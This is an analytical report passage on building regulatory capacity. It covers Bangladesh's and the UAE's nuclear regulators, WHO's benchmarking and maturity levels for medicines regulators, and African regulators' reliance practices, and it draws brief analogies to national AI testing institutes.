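World Nuclear News calls the April document an operating licence, while Nuclear Engineering International calls it a commissioning licence. The second name fits better, because BAERA approved the later steps separately. On 8 October it allowed the operator to start a chain reaction, according to *Rooppur's first reactor gets criticality approval, raising hopes of December grid power* (2026). Three weeks later it allowed the reactor to begin producing power, according to *Rooppur's first unit cleared to begin power startup* (2026). On 17 November the plant supplied the national grid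 for the first time, in a trial that the operator expected to last eight to ten hours, according to World Nuclear News' *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy* (2026). As of early December 2026, Rooppur 1 is still in its test phase and has not begun full commercial operation.

Some of the older weaknesses probably remain. According to *What must change before Rooppur nuclear plant goes live*, an opinion piece The Daily Star published before start-up, most of the regulations needed to operate the plant were still missing. The 2022 team had asked for new rules as a priority. In August 2025 an IAEA team that examined the operator's readiness called for further improvement in fire safety and the supervision of plant operations (IAEA, 2025). Md Shafiqul Islam, a professor of nuclear engineering at the University of Dhaka, argued in 2026 that BAERA was not yet able to license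 small modular reactors, a newer type that Bangladesh is considering (bne IntelliNews, *Bangladesh should strengthen nuclear expertise before investing in SMRs*).

### Which dependence shrank

Unlike the regulators in Ukraine and Armenia, neither regulator depended mainly on foreign aid, so no donor could have closed one by withdrawing support. The budget of the UAE's regulator, FANR, goes through the country's finance department. Bangladesh's regulator, BAERA, gets about 60% of its regular income from licence fees and the rest from the government, which also provides extra funds for building its capacity.

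The UAE's greater wealth mattered mainly because it let FANR employ foreign experts directly. An American engineer on FANR's payroll takes instructions from FANR, can question a Korean report and trains Emirati colleagues. BAERA's Russian advisers work for another employer, and their contract has them do the work that BAERA's staff would need to practise. FANR could also reduce its dependence on foreign experts more easily, because a regulator can replace its own employees one at a time.

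Of these dependences, only foreign staffing in the UAE has published figures showing a decline. FANR probably needs KINS less now that it has licensed four reactors of the same design, but nobody has published a measure of that. In Bangladesh, five of the six inspectors recruited in 2015 left, which suggests that reliance on Russian experts was not shrinking by 2022. The plant may also tie Bangladesh to Russia for a long time, since it is designed to run for 60 years and the country's policy is to return spent fuel to its supplier.

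Both countries continued to use the IAEA's reviews. Countries with long-established regulators invite them too, so this is hardly a weakness. By 2011 the UAE was sending its own people on review missions to South Korea and Spain. A regulator learns a good deal from inspecting another country's system, and a new AI institute could ask to join a review team well before it is ready to lead one.

The division of work between FANR and KINS would suit AI testing quite well. A British or American test of a model's hacking ability should be valid in Dhaka, much as the Korean review of the reactor design was valid in Abu Dhabi. Somebody local has to examine how the model behaves in Bengali or inside a Bangladeshi bank, as with the soil under the plant. FANR had a written agreement with the Korean regulator, but an AI institute may not get a similar one, since the White House might never publish the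 details of its reviews of new models.

Most states cannot afford 80 foreign specialists, but an AI institute would need far fewer than a nuclear regulator. Five experienced evaluators, employed by the institute and overseen by a national board, would probably help it more than a larger number of visiting trainers. These evaluators would be expensive because frontier labs compete for the same people. Copying the scholarships that required five years' service would cost less, but the institute would have to pay its graduates enough to keep them afterwards.

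Rooppur's second reactor will give Bangladesh a good opportunity to find out how much BAERA has learned. It is the same type as the first, and the World Nuclear Association expects it to start up in 2027. BAERA's staff have now been through the whole sequence once, with the first reactor. If they review most of the second reactor's documents themselves and send the Russians only the hardest questions, BAERA's dependence on Russian help is shrinking. BAERA could show this by publishing who reviewed what for each reactor.

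## How the World Health Organization scores medicines regulators

Unlike the foreign experts who review nuclear regulators, the World Health Organization (WHO) gives medicines regulators a grade. Its assessors score a country's regulatory system on more than 250 items and convert the scores into a maturity level from 1 to 4. How much a minister or a foreign buyer should trust that level depends on what the assessors score and how they combine the scores.

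### From vaccines to all medical products

WHO began assessing regulators in 1997 and at first looked only at how they oversaw vaccines. UN agencies buy vaccines for many countries' immunisation programmes, and WHO vets those vaccines in a process called prequalification. A vaccine can pass only if the regulator that oversees it works to an acceptable standard. A weak regulator can prevent its country's vaccine makers from selling to UN agencies, which gives governments a reason to care about the assessment.

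WHO later extended the work to medicines, while the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) and bodies outside the UN wrote their own tools. Khadem Broojerdi, Baran Sillo and colleagues (2020), most of whom are on the WHO team that runs the programme, recall in *The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool* that the overlapping tools confused regulators and gave them extra work. In 2013 WHO began to merge its tools into one, the Global Benchmarking Tool. The following year its member governments passed a resolution telling it to use such tools and help countries act on the results.

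WHO published the current version of its Global Benchmarking Tool, Revision VI, in November 2018 and first used it in Ghana and El Salvador the following spring. It replaced all of WHO's earlier tools, according to PAHO's *The WHO global benchmarking tool (GBT)*. WHO has used this tool and the earlier ones to assess regulators in more than 150 countries, according to its manual for assessors (WHO, 2023).

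The idea of maturity levels comes from ISO 9004, an international quality management standard for any kind of organisation. European medicines agencies had used it to compare themselves since 2004.

### What the assessors examine

WHO grades a country's whole regulatory system, because several bodies may share the work. One agency may approve medicines while a separate laboratory tests them and an immunisation programme collects reports of side effects. Patients' safety depends on all of them doing their jobs and sharing information.

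The tool has nine parts. One covers the national system as a whole, including its laws, leadership and money. The other eight cover what regulators do:

- approving products for sale (registration and marketing authorisation)
- collecting and investigating reports of side effects (vigilance)
- checking products already on the market
- licensing manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies
- inspecting them
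- testing products in a laboratory
- overseeing clinical trials
- checking batches of vaccine before their maker may sell them (lot release)

Extended versions add items for blood products and medical devices.

Each part contains indicators, and each indicator contains sub-indicators, the smallest items that assessors score. Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues count 268 sub-indicators. WHO also sorts the indicators into nine categories that cut across the parts: law and guidelines, organisation and governance, policy and planning, leadership and crisis management, transparency, quality and risk management, the regulatory process, resources, and monitoring of progress and impact. Assessors can use the categories to see, for example, whether a country is short of staff everywhere or only in its inspectorate.

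WHO assigns every sub-indicator to one of the four levels, and PAHO has published the breakdown for vigilance. The level 1 items are mostly about law, such as whether it provides for a national vigilance system and lets the regulator rely on safety decisions made abroad. At level 2 the regulator needs a clear structure for the work and the power to make companies run further safety studies. Most items belong to level 3. They include working procedures for collecting and investigating reports, staff training records, and evidence that the regulator changes earlier decisions in response to what it learns. At level 4 the regulator also actively searches for problems, regularly reassesses whether products' benefits outweigh their risks, and measures its own performance.

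Every sub-indicator has a fact sheet listing what the assessor should look for, which is partly why WHO's published tool is 350 pages long.

### One item in detail

Sub-indicator RS02.04 covers the regulator's independence from researchers, manufacturers, distributors, wholesalers and whoever buys medicines for the state. It belongs to the part on the national system, and WHO assigns it to level 2.

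In some countries the regulator used to make vaccines, and so judged its own products. The fact sheet rules this out. It also rules out putting the regulator under an institution it regulates, letting a manufacturer's laboratory do the regulator's tests, and letting people with an interest in selling a product sit on the bodies that decide on it. WHO allows a regulator to stay within a ministry of health that buys medicines, but it wants documents showing that the regulator decides independently of the purchasing office.

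The assessor asks for organisation charts of the regulatory system and the regulator, and for the documents that define what each body does. The assessor uses these to determine whether the regulator does any research, manufacturing or distribution, and whom it answers to. Having scientists on staff does not lower the regulator's score if their research creates no conflict of interest. Assessors cannot mark this sub-indicator as not applicable to a country, as they can with some others.

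The assessor then chooses one of four grades. WHO defines the grades in general terms in the manual and for each sub-indicator in the fact sheet.

| Grade | Score | General definition | Definition for RS02.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not implemented | 0 | No evidence of any implementation | No evidence of independence |
| Ongoing implementation | 0.25 | Some steps taken, but not in place in full | No evidence of independence, but demonstrable steps towards it |
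| Partially implemented | 0.75 | Fully in place, but only recently | Some steps taken, but independence not yet in place |
| Fully implemented | 1 | Fully in place, and consistently so over time | Documents show that the regulator is independent |

The two definitions of "partially implemented" conflict. Under the general definition, a regulator that became independent last month scores 0.75. Under the fact sheet's definition, 0.75 is for a regulator that is not yet independent, and it is hard to tell such a regulator apart from one that scores 0.25. Two careful assessors could therefore differ by half a point on the same regulator. This disagreement would change a country's percentage score but not its maturity level, because the rule for maturity levels treats 0.25 and 0.75 alike.

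A bigger limitation is that this item lists only documents as evidence. An organisation chart shows whom the director reports to, but not whether a minister telephones the director about a particular factory. Assessors also interview staff, who may mention such a call.

### From 268 scores to one level

WHO works out a separate level for each of the nine parts. In the table below, "incomplete" means an item has either of the two middle grades, and "absent" means it scores 0.

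| Level | WHO's description | Items that must be fully implemented | Items that may be incomplete | Items that may be absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements of a regulatory system exist | No minimum | Any number | Any number |
| 2 | An evolving system that partly performs essential functions | 95% of level 1 and 2 items | 5% of level 1 and 2 items | None |
| 3 | A stable, well-functioning and integrated system | All level 1 and 2 items, and 90% of level 3 items | 10% of level 3 items | None |
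| 4 | Advanced performance and continuous improvement | All level 1, 2 and 3 items, and 80% of level 4 items | 20% of level 4 items | None |

The last column applies to items at or below the given level, so a regulator can reach level 2 without completing any level 3 items. A country that reaches level 3 overall with some items incomplete also needs a plan to finish them within a year.

In the first of WHO's two examples, the part on approving products for sale has six level 1 items and two level 2 items. Five percent of eight is 0.4, which WHO rounds up to allow one incomplete item. This part is at level 2 if one item is incomplete and the other seven are fully implemented, but at level 1 if that item is absent. Level 2 also requires that fewer than 5% of the level 1 and 2 items across all the parts are incomplete, so a regulator cannot use the rounded-up allowance in every part.

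Seven full items and one absent item score 87.5% (7 out of 8), while seven full items and one at 0.25 score 90.6% (7.25 out of 8). The scores differ by about three percentage points, but the first case is level 1 and the second is level 2 because the level depends on whether anything basic is missing, not on the average.

The second example is the part on the national system, which has four items at level 1, seven at level 2, 27 at level 3 and 22 at level 4. If one of the eleven items at levels 1 and 2 is absent, the result is level 1, and if one is incomplete, the result is level 2. If all eleven are in place and two level 3 items are incomplete, the result is level 3. To explain this last result, WHO gives 10% of the level 3 items as 2.2, which it rounds to two, but 10% of 27 is 2.7. WHO probably used the number of level 4 items by mistake, since 10% of 22 is 2.2.

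The conclusion still holds, because two incomplete items are within either allowance. However, the correct allowance of 2.7 items rounds to three, and three items out of 27 is 11%, which is over the 10% limit. WHO's written rule on rounding covers only allowances of one item or less, so it does not settle whether a regulator with three incomplete items would pass. In practice, WHO's software does the calculation.

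A country's overall level is the level of its lowest-scoring part. A regulator at level 3 in everything except laboratory testing, where it is at level 2, is at level 2 overall. A regulator could fully implement 267 of the 268 items and still be at level 1 if the missing item were tied to level 1 or 2. Independence from manufacturers is one such item, so a regulator that runs its own vaccine factory would be at level 1.

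This rule is harsh, but an average would be worse because it would let a country make up for a missing law with a well-run website. Good procedures for approving medicines do little for patients if nobody inspects the factories. But the overall level hides progress, since a regulator can close dozens of gaps over several years and stay at level 1 throughout. WHO seems aware of this, since it lets its staff withhold the overall level during a country's self-assessment to avoid discouraging weaker regulators. The levels and scores for each part give a fairer picture of what has changed.

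WHO also accepts that some poor countries cannot realistically reach level 3 in every regulatory function. It advises them to concentrate on the functions that add the most value, such as registration, licensing and market surveillance, and to rely heavily on stronger regulators' assessments for the rest.

### From self-scoring to appeal

A country has to ask for an assessment. Some governments want details of what to improve, and others want formal recognition of a level they think they have reached. WHO cannot meet every request at once, so it prioritizes them based on, among other things, whether a country exports medicines or is about to take over purchasing from the UN. It also expects evidence that the government will pay for improvements.

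The regulator's staff first grade their own agency on every sub-indicator, justify each grade, upload the evidence and propose improvements. WHO, or an expert acting for it, then checks that they have covered everything and that the evidence supports the grades. The two sides also agree on which items do not apply. This can change the percentages, because WHO removes those items from the total before calculating them.

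The formal visit comes next, and WHO's template allows five days for it. A team of WHO staff and assessors from other countries' regulators receives the regulator's scores and evidence at least two weeks beforehand. The assessors split up by function and spend the first three days interviewing staff and checking documents. On the fourth day they agree on their findings and discuss them with the regulator's managers, and on the fifth they present the results.

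WHO bars anyone who has given a regulator technical support or advice from joining the team that assesses it. The European aid programme for nuclear regulators had no such safeguard when it paid Riskaudit to score regulators that Riskaudit had helped. But WHO's rule applies only to individuals. WHO itself helps countries prepare, grades them and then helps them improve, and its own programme looks successful when their levels rise.

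The country can influence the assessment at several points, including the choice of assessors. It sees the list of assessors at least 30 working days before the visit and can ask WHO to replace anyone who is not on WHO's staff, if it gives a good reason. This is a sensible protection when an assessor comes from a rival vaccine exporter, for example, but a government could also use it to avoid an assessor known for being tough. WHO decides each case, and a member of its staff always leads the team. The process is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often countries object or why.

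The team discusses its scores with the regulator's staff and may change them in response. If the two sides cannot agree, the team's score stands. The regulator then has 20 working days to comment on the draft report. It can submit new evidence that may change the result, including proof that it has fixed a fault since the visit. WHO aims to issue the final report within 180 days of the visit.

Each sub-indicator that is not fully implemented leads to at least one recommendation in an institutional development plan. This work plan normally covers two to three years and lists what the country will do about each gap, who is responsible, the deadline, the rough cost and who might pay. WHO regards the plan as the main product of the assessment. The regulator is responsible for carrying it out and keeping it up to date, but most countries need outside funding or training. WHO coordinates that help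 through a group of donors and established regulators called the Coalition of Interested Parties.

Tying the help to the gaps in this way is an advantage over the European nuclear aid, which was often measured only by the number of courses and machines provided. A donor who pays for inspection training can later check whether the inspection items have moved from 0.25 to 1. But a plan written to raise scores will favour whatever the tool measures.

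WHO may return at any time to check progress on the plan. If it has recognised a regulator at level 3 or above, it normally repeats the assessment every three to seven years, sooner where the risk is higher. A new law, a reorganisation or a serious incident can also bring the next assessment forward. An agency could lose its best staff within a year, so an old level deserves less trust than a recent one.

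A regulator that disputes its result can appeal through WHO's office in its country. If WHO's headquarters led the assessment, the responsible director has 60 days to reply and may ask a special committee for advice. WHO's regional offices have their own procedures for the assessments they lead.

### What a level measures

WHO designed the tool to score a regulator's inputs (such as laws and budgets), its processes, and the outputs those processes are meant to produce. It does not score the quality of the medicines in a country's pharmacies.

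Regulators can also choose to report 56 quantitative indicators to WHO, such as how many batches of substandard or falsified products they found in the past year, how many they tested and how many inspectors they employ. These figures don't affect a regulator's level. WHO has reasonable grounds for not scoring them, because a regulator that finds many bad batches may have a dangerous market or a very good laboratory. Still, two regulators with equally good procedures can get the same level even if one tests far more medicines than the other.

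Assessors also judge staff competence mostly indirectly. They check that the regulator requires its staff to have the right skills, and infer from its decisions and reports whether they do. They also make two direct checks, usually before the formal visit. In an observed audit, they watch the country's inspectors at work in a factory, and in a vigilance field visit, they see how side-effect reporting works in practice. WHO normally skips the observed audit for active members of the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, an international scheme for inspectors, on the grounds that the scheme has already examined them.

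A full score requires a regulator to show that it has done something repeatedly, which is much harder to fake than a certificate from a training course. A regulator's level is therefore good evidence that the country has the necessary laws and procedures and uses them. It is weaker evidence that the staff would notice a subtle fault in a clinical trial.

Levels are also not fully comparable, because countries can be assessed on different items. A country can ask WHO to assess its oversight of medicines only, which removes lot release from the assessment. A country that has no drug factories and does not inspect factories abroad can drop the items on inspecting manufacturers. One that gets all its vaccines through the UN and wants an assessment only for vaccines can leave out both laboratory testing and lot release. These adjustments are sensible, since a country should not fail for not inspecting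 factories it does not have. But a small importer and a large vaccine producer can both be at level 3 after passing different sets of items, so anyone who relies on the level needs to know what the assessment covered.

WHO publishes results only for regulators that reach level 3 or 4, and outsiders often cannot find out more than the level. WHO shares the detailed scores with donors and other countries if the regulator agrees, and otherwise keeps them confidential. This probably makes weak regulators more willing to take part and more honest when they score themselves, but it also means that patients in the countries with the weakest regulators are the least likely to see the results. By contrast, when a government publishes a nuclear review, anyone can read what problems it found.

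### WHO-Listed Authorities

Regulators that want to rely on foreign approvals, and agencies that buy medicines for poor countries, need to know which regulators' approvals are good enough. For years they used a list of "stringent regulatory authorities". A regulator qualified by belonging to an international body that harmonises medicines rules, or by having certain formal ties to it. In 2017 WHO limited the list to regulators that had qualified before 23 October 2015, so others could not get onto it by improving. PAHO describes "stringent regulatory authority" as a pragmatic label that WHO developed without first evaluating any regulators.

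WHO has replaced it with a separate status, the WHO-Listed Authority, which depends partly on how well a regulator performs. In 2020, Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues still described listing regulators that had reached level 3 or 4 on the benchmarking tool. The policy that WHO (2021) adopted, and has since revised, is stricter. A regulator must be at level 3 overall before it can apply, which by WHO's 2025 estimate excludes about two-thirds of member states. It must also meet the level 4 requirements for the functions and products it wants the listing to cover, and then pass a performance evaluation. The added evaluation suggests that WHO did not consider a maturity level enough for one country to trust another's decisions.

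The evaluators check whether the regulator's actual work consistently meets international standards over time. WHO's 272-page *Manual for the performance evaluation of regulatory authorities* explains how they do this for each function. They still do not examine the staff directly. In slides on the plan, WHO (2020) described a regulator's outputs as a proxy for its competence. The proxy is fairly good, since someone who reads a regulator's assessment of a new drug can usually tell whether the people who wrote it understood the data. WHO will not list a regulator for a function that it leaves entirely to foreign regulators.

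An advisory committee reviews the evaluation and recommends whether to list the regulator. The first listing lasts five years. A renewed listing has no end date, but WHO keeps monitoring the regulator and can remove it from the list. If it does, WHO publishes its reasons. A listing can cover a single function or type of product, so it is more precise than an overall level. For example, a regulator that excels only at vaccines can be listed for vaccines, provided the rest of its work is at level 3.

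By December 2025 the list had 41 authorities from 39 countries, according to WHO (2025). All the regulators formerly classed as stringent had moved onto it, and Indonesia's had become the first stand-alone regulator from a middle-income country to join.

For medical devices, WHO has temporarily returned to something like the old method. On 1 July, WHO (2026) published a transitional list of twelve national or regional regulators, including those of the United States, China, Russia and Singapore. It chose them because they were already on an earlier list of recognised regulators or belonged to the management committee of an international forum. They will keep this status for five years after WHO publishes its guidance on evaluating device regulators. Until WHO evaluates them, hospitals that use their decisions are relying on their reputation and membership, as buyers of medicines used to do.

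## What happened to the medicines regulators that were scored

WHO-led teams had placed 19 national regulators at maturity level 3 or 4 by October 2025, according to Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo's *A Road Map for Strengthening and Diversifying Regulatory Pathways in Africa* (2026). WHO's *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs) operating at maturity level 3 (ML3)* (2026) was last updated on 24 August 2026, when WHO announced that Mozambique had reached level 3. The total should now be at least 20, unless a country has fallen below level 3.

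Nineteen is only about a tenth of WHO's 194 member states, but most rich countries' regulators appear on the separate list of WHO-Listed Authorities, which had 41 names in December 2025. Even with no overlap, the two lists would total 60 regulators, a little under a third of the membership. In 2018 WHO reported that less than 30% of the world's medicines regulators had the capacity to do their job, according to Citizen Digital's *Tanzania 1st African nation to reach WHO top medicine scheme*. An estimate of capacity is not the same as a count of formal recognitions, but the two figures give little sign of much progress worldwide.

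### Ten African countries at level 3

Africa has moved further, at least among its top regulators. Tanzania became the first African country to reach level 3, in 2018, and Ghana, Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa followed. Zimbabwe became the sixth in 2024. Senegal, Rwanda and Ethiopia came next, and Mozambique became the tenth, according to the WHO announcement reproduced in WebWire's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*.

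Most African regulators are still at level 1, the bottom of the scale. Of the 47 member states in WHO's African region, which excludes Egypt, seven were at level 3 in mid-2025, Ethiopia was still at level 2, 37 were at level 1 and two had no data, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy* (2025). WHO had formally assessed only 15 of the region's regulators, including the seven at level 3, so at least 29 of the 37 at level 1 had only scored themselves. These self-assessments are probably about right, because a government has little reason to put itself at the bottom.

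Level 1 covers a wide range of regulators, because one missing basic item is enough to keep a country there. 46 of the 47 countries could assess a product's quality before approving it, but only 25 regularly checked all kinds of medical products already on sale.

The ten countries' levels also cover different products. South Africa's level covers only vaccines, including those produced domestically, while Mozambique's covers medicines and imported vaccines. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo found that, of the 14 African countries with plans to make vaccines, only Egypt and South Africa had a regulator good enough at overseeing vaccine production for local makers to seek WHO prequalification.

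### Zimbabwe's reported rise to level 4

Zimbabwe may have become the first African country to go beyond level 3. WHO scheduled an assessment of its regulator, the Medicines Control Authority of Zimbabwe, for 27 April to 1 May 2026, according to 263Chat's *Zim Targets Continental First in High-Stakes WHO Health Review* (2026). Pembere's *WHO Team in Zimbabwe to Assess MCAZ for Top Global Regulatory Standard* quotes Alan Fauconnier, who led the team of eleven, as saying its objective was both to support the regulator and to assess it.

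Manyasi (2026), in the newspaper opinion piece *What China's biotechnology rise means for Zimbabwe*, wrote that Zimbabwe's regulator reached level 4 in July, the fourth in the world to do so. *Regulatory Spotlight*, a blog post by the consultancy Sathguru, makes the same claim and names the other three countries as Singapore, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. Neither is an official source. In its August announcement about Mozambique, WHO lists Zimbabwe among the African countries that have reached level 3 but doesn't say it has reached level 4, which WHO would surely have mentioned as a first for Africa. Without confirmation from WHO or the regulator, level 3 is the safer figure to use.

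WHO has set up a group of independent experts to advise it on whether the assessors' findings support each award of level 3 or 4. Mozambique was among the first countries to go through this review. The review is a useful check, although WHO still makes the final decision.

### How Tanzania reached level 3

Tanzania's regulator took a long time to reach level 3, but it has been there longer than any other in Africa. According to *Strengthening regulation for medical products in Tanzania*, a Pharmacy Board regulated medicines, licensed pharmacies and registered pharmacists from 1978 to 2003, but nobody regulated medical devices or cosmetics.

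A 2003 law created the Tanzania Food and Drugs Authority to oversee medicines, food, cosmetics and devices. *Reforms*, a case study of the change, describes how the new authority took over the board's employees, infrastructure and fees for registering, importing and exporting products. It also received a share of government funds. The Pharmacy Council, which took over the regulation of pharmacists, started with very little money and a registrar as its only employee. Like Singapore's AI safety institute, the medicines authority began with people who already knew the work.

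WHO prequalified the authority's chemistry laboratory in January 2011, seven years before the country reached level 3, and its microbiology laboratory in November 2021. A WHO inspection report describes three main laboratories and 27 smaller centres at ports, regional offices and some hospitals. The smaller centres have portable testing kits, so staff can screen a shipment where it enters the country and send only some samples to a laboratory.

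In WHO's 2018 assessment, the authorities on the Tanzanian mainland and in Zanzibar first scored themselves. After a formal evaluation, WHO required them to make several changes. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Tanzania is first African country to reach an important milestone* reports that the mainland authority met every indicator for level 3 in the last assessment, fifteen years after its creation. The office concluded that the authority's doctors, pharmacists, chemists and technicians had the skills to evaluate medical products. That conclusion was too strong, because WHO's tool mostly measures staff skills indirectly, through procedures and decisions.

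In 2019 the government moved the regulation of food and cosmetics to the national standards bureau, and the authority became the Tanzania Medicines and Medical Devices Authority. WHO reassessed it in 2023 and left it at level 3, as allAfrica's *Tanzania* reports. The authority announced the result in October 2025, about two years later, although WHO aims to issue its final report within 180 days of a visit.

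The government supplies about 12% of the authority's income, and most of the rest comes from fees. The authority's reported staffing is 1.76 people per million Tanzanians, or roughly 120 in total. That seems very few for an agency with three laboratories and 27 screening centres, so the count may leave out some staff.

### Six regulators at the same level

The staffing and income figures come from a comparison of working practices by the six African regulators that had reached level 3 by June 2024. Five completed a standard questionnaire on their organisation, review times and decision-making. For Egypt, a senior employee of the regulator collected the answers from its public website. People from all six agencies wrote up the results, including Adam Fimbo and Richard Rukwata, who head the Tanzanian and Zimbabwean regulators. They know the work better than outsiders do, but they were describing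 their own agencies, and no independent body checked the answers against files.

The admissions of weakness are therefore more convincing than the praise. All six agencies had too few staff to carry out their full mandate. Their assessors are mostly pharmacists, who can judge the quality of a generic (a copy of an existing medicine) but often can't judge the animal studies behind a new one. Judging those studies requires toxicologists, and nobody has published how many Africa has. Only Tanzania's agency had fully introduced a formal, periodic check on the quality of its own decisions.

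The six regulators also differ in staffing and autonomy, despite sharing a level. Egypt's has 30 staff for every million people, about seventeen times Tanzania's reported ratio. Ghana's is the only one that is not an autonomous agency, so a regulator can evidently reach level 3 without formal autonomy.

### How one regulator relies on another

None of the six reviews every application from scratch. WHO's collaborative registration procedure gives them an organised way to rely on work that WHO or a trusted regulator has already done. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo date the procedure to 2019, but it must be older, because slides by Azatyan (2022) cite WHO guidelines from 2016 for prequalified products and from 2018 for products approved by a stringent regulator.

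Suppose a company makes an HIV medicine that WHO has prequalified, and wants to sell it in Zimbabwe. Prequalification lets UN agencies buy the medicine, but the company still has to register it with Zimbabwe's regulator. Under the procedure, WHO shares its assessment of the company's data, its findings from inspecting the factory, and its test results. The regulator's staff can use these instead of repeating the work.

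National regulators still have to confirm that the product in the application is the one WHO assessed. If the company has moved production to another factory, WHO's inspection of the old one is of little use. For its fastest route for vaccines and other biological products, Egypt's regulator asks for a letter confirming that the product is the same. It also asks for the full technical file, the foreign regulator's complete assessment report, and every question that regulator asked the company, with the answers. A national regulator also has to check local matters, such as whether the label suits the country's patients. It then approves or refuses the product, and it keeps full legal responsibility even if a mistake came from someone else's report.

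Regulators review medicines at three depths. In a verification, they mainly check that the product matches the one a trusted body approved. In an abridged review, they also examine selected parts of the data. In a full review, they assess all the data. The table gives the mean time that four of the six regulators took to approve generics and WHO-prequalified medicines in 2023, with the number of products in brackets where the agency gave one.

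| Regulator | Full review | Abridged review | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 56 days (534) | 116 days (43) | 128 days (3) |
| South Africa | 240 working days | 232 working days | 146 working days |
| Tanzania | 85 days (359) | none | not used |
| Zimbabwe | 31 months (112) | 24 months (40) | 10 months (5) |

In Zimbabwe, verification took about a third as long as a full review. In South Africa, verifying medicines with a new active ingredient took 32 working days, compared with 243 for a full review. But in Ghana, verifications and abridged reviews took about twice as long as full reviews. Ghana's three verifications are too few to mean much, and the products may have differed, but its 43 abridged reviews are stronger evidence. One likely reason for the delays is that the regulators have to wait for the foreign reports. The six agencies listed slow replies from trusted regulators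 among the main obstacles to their work.

The reported times may be too short, because Ghana and South Africa probably left out the time applications spent in the queue. The times supposedly run from receipt of the application to approval, but Ghana also reported that applications wait two to six months before anyone assesses them, which doesn't fit its average of 56 days. South Africa reported a queue of about a year, longer than its average for a full review.

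Zimbabwe missed its own target of 480 days, or about 16 months, by a wide margin. If its level 4 is real, it is Africa's highest-scoring regulator, but it was the slowest of these four only three years earlier. It may have become faster since, but patients waiting for a medicine can't assume that a high level means a quick decision.

Collaborative registration has also spread slowly. By 2023, 59 countries had signed up for medicines and 49 for vaccines, but few had completed registrations through it. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo blame cumbersome rules and voluntary participation. They put the historical average time to register a new product in sub-Saharan Africa at four to seven years, compared with six to twelve months in rich countries.

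A regulator that relies on WHO also has to wait for it to assess each product. The prequalification programme has a small permanent staff, and by one estimate the products it has prequalified make up only about 10% of WHO's list of essential medicines. It prequalified the first mpox vaccine in September 2024, nearly two years after Europe and North America had begun to use it. A state that leaves all its frontier AI testing to one foreign institute would risk similar delays.

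WHO may soon rely on national regulators in turn. In March 2025 it published draft rules that would shorten prequalification reviews for products approved by a WHO-Listed Authority and create an easier route for products approved by a level 3 or 4 regulator. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo expect WHO would still have to check more of the work of level 3 and 4 regulators, because each can be good at some functions and weaker at others. If the draft takes effect, a Tanzanian approval could help a medicine qualify for purchase by UN agencies.

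### When reliance builds skill

Whether a regulator learns anything from reliance depends on what its staff do with the time they save. Ghana's regulator fully reviewed 534 generics in 2023. It would have had less time for them if its assessors had also repeated a larger agency's work on new medicines. Many generics go to markets that the largest regulators don't cover, so there may be no trusted assessment of them to rely on.

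A regulator that always relies on others' assessments of the hardest products won't learn to assess them itself. Ghana approved 16 medicines with new active ingredients in 2023, all through abridged review. Zimbabwe approved 27, 24 of them after full reviews that took an average of 33 months. Zimbabwe's assessors presumably got more practice, but patients waited longer for medicines that somebody else may already have examined.

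Joint reviews are a reasonable compromise. In the ZaZiBoNa scheme, named after Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia, regulators in southern Africa share the work of assessing applications. They assessed 333 in the first ten years. The median time to a recommendation was 12 months, compared with about 21 months under some national procedures. Assessors from a small agency have to read the data and defend their opinion to colleagues, which they might never do if they received a finished report from Geneva.

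A regulator could also keep its skills up by fully reviewing a few of the products each year that it would normally approve using a foreign regulator's assessment. Its staff would write their own assessment before reading the foreign one, then compare the two. Bangladesh's nuclear regulator did something similar when it reviewed safety documents before sending them to its Russian advisers. The comparison is most useful when the two assessments disagree, because the staff then find out either what they missed or that the foreign regulator was wrong.

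### The contaminated syrups

In 2022, about 70 children in The Gambia died of kidney injury after taking cough and fever syrups made in India. About 200 children died in Indonesia in a separate outbreak linked to syrups from local companies. The syrups contained diethylene glycol or ethylene glycol, toxic industrial solvents that can get into a medicine when a supplier passes them off as a harmless ingredient or lets them contaminate one. India's government disputed the link to the Gambian deaths, but WHO's laboratory tests had found the solvents in the Indian products.

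A manufacturer can prevent such deaths by testing its ingredients before using them. A regulator can inspect the factory to make sure it does, and the importing country can test the finished syrup.

India had a good score from WHO at the time. In 2017 assessors put it at level 4 for five functions, including marketing authorisation and the release of vaccine batches, and at level 3 for the other four, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In 2024, after WHO had made the criteria stricter, India kept level 3. Both assessments covered how India approves vaccines, inspects the factories that make them and tests the batches, but did not cover how it oversees the makers of cheap syrup.

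A regulator can be much stricter about one product than another. WHO's *Regulatory Agencies* sets out what a vaccine-producing country's regulator must do before its manufacturers can seek prequalification, including regular factory inspections and a system for releasing each batch. Regulators normally don't check each batch of cough syrup before it goes on sale. India's central regulator is also directly involved in licensing vaccine factories, while state governments license most other drug factories. A level for vaccines therefore gave a Gambian importer no assurance about the syrups.

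WHO's lists state which products each level covers. WHO's *List of transitional WLAs*, for example, shows Tanzania at level 3 for medicines and Viet Nam at level 3 for vaccines. Press releases and speeches tend to shorten this to "level 3", so a buyer who reads only the number can easily misjudge which products it covers.

Indonesia is a more worrying case for WHO's system, because its regulator has since joined the WHO-Listed Authorities, which requires more than level 3. The agency may have fixed whatever let the contaminated syrups onto the market. But WHO could make the listing more convincing by publishing what its evaluators found about the agency's handling of ingredients and factory inspections after 2022.

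### Levels and the quality of medicines

The Gambia was not among the eight countries in WHO's African region above level 1 in 2025. Its case fits the idea that patients are safer where the regulator is at a higher level, since a country with little ability to test imports depends on the exporter's honesty and the exporter's regulator. But one disaster can't establish the pattern. A country's level also reflects its wealth, and richer countries can afford better suppliers, hospitals and laboratories.

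Measurements of the medicines themselves would be better evidence. WHO collected 1,700 samples in surveys in 2019 and 2020. Its contracted laboratories fully tested 437 antibiotics and antimalarials and found quality problems in 190 (43%). The surveyors may have sent the most suspicious samples for full testing, so the share of such medicines in Africa with quality problems may be lower. WHO's regional office gives only the overall total, so nobody can compare countries at different levels.

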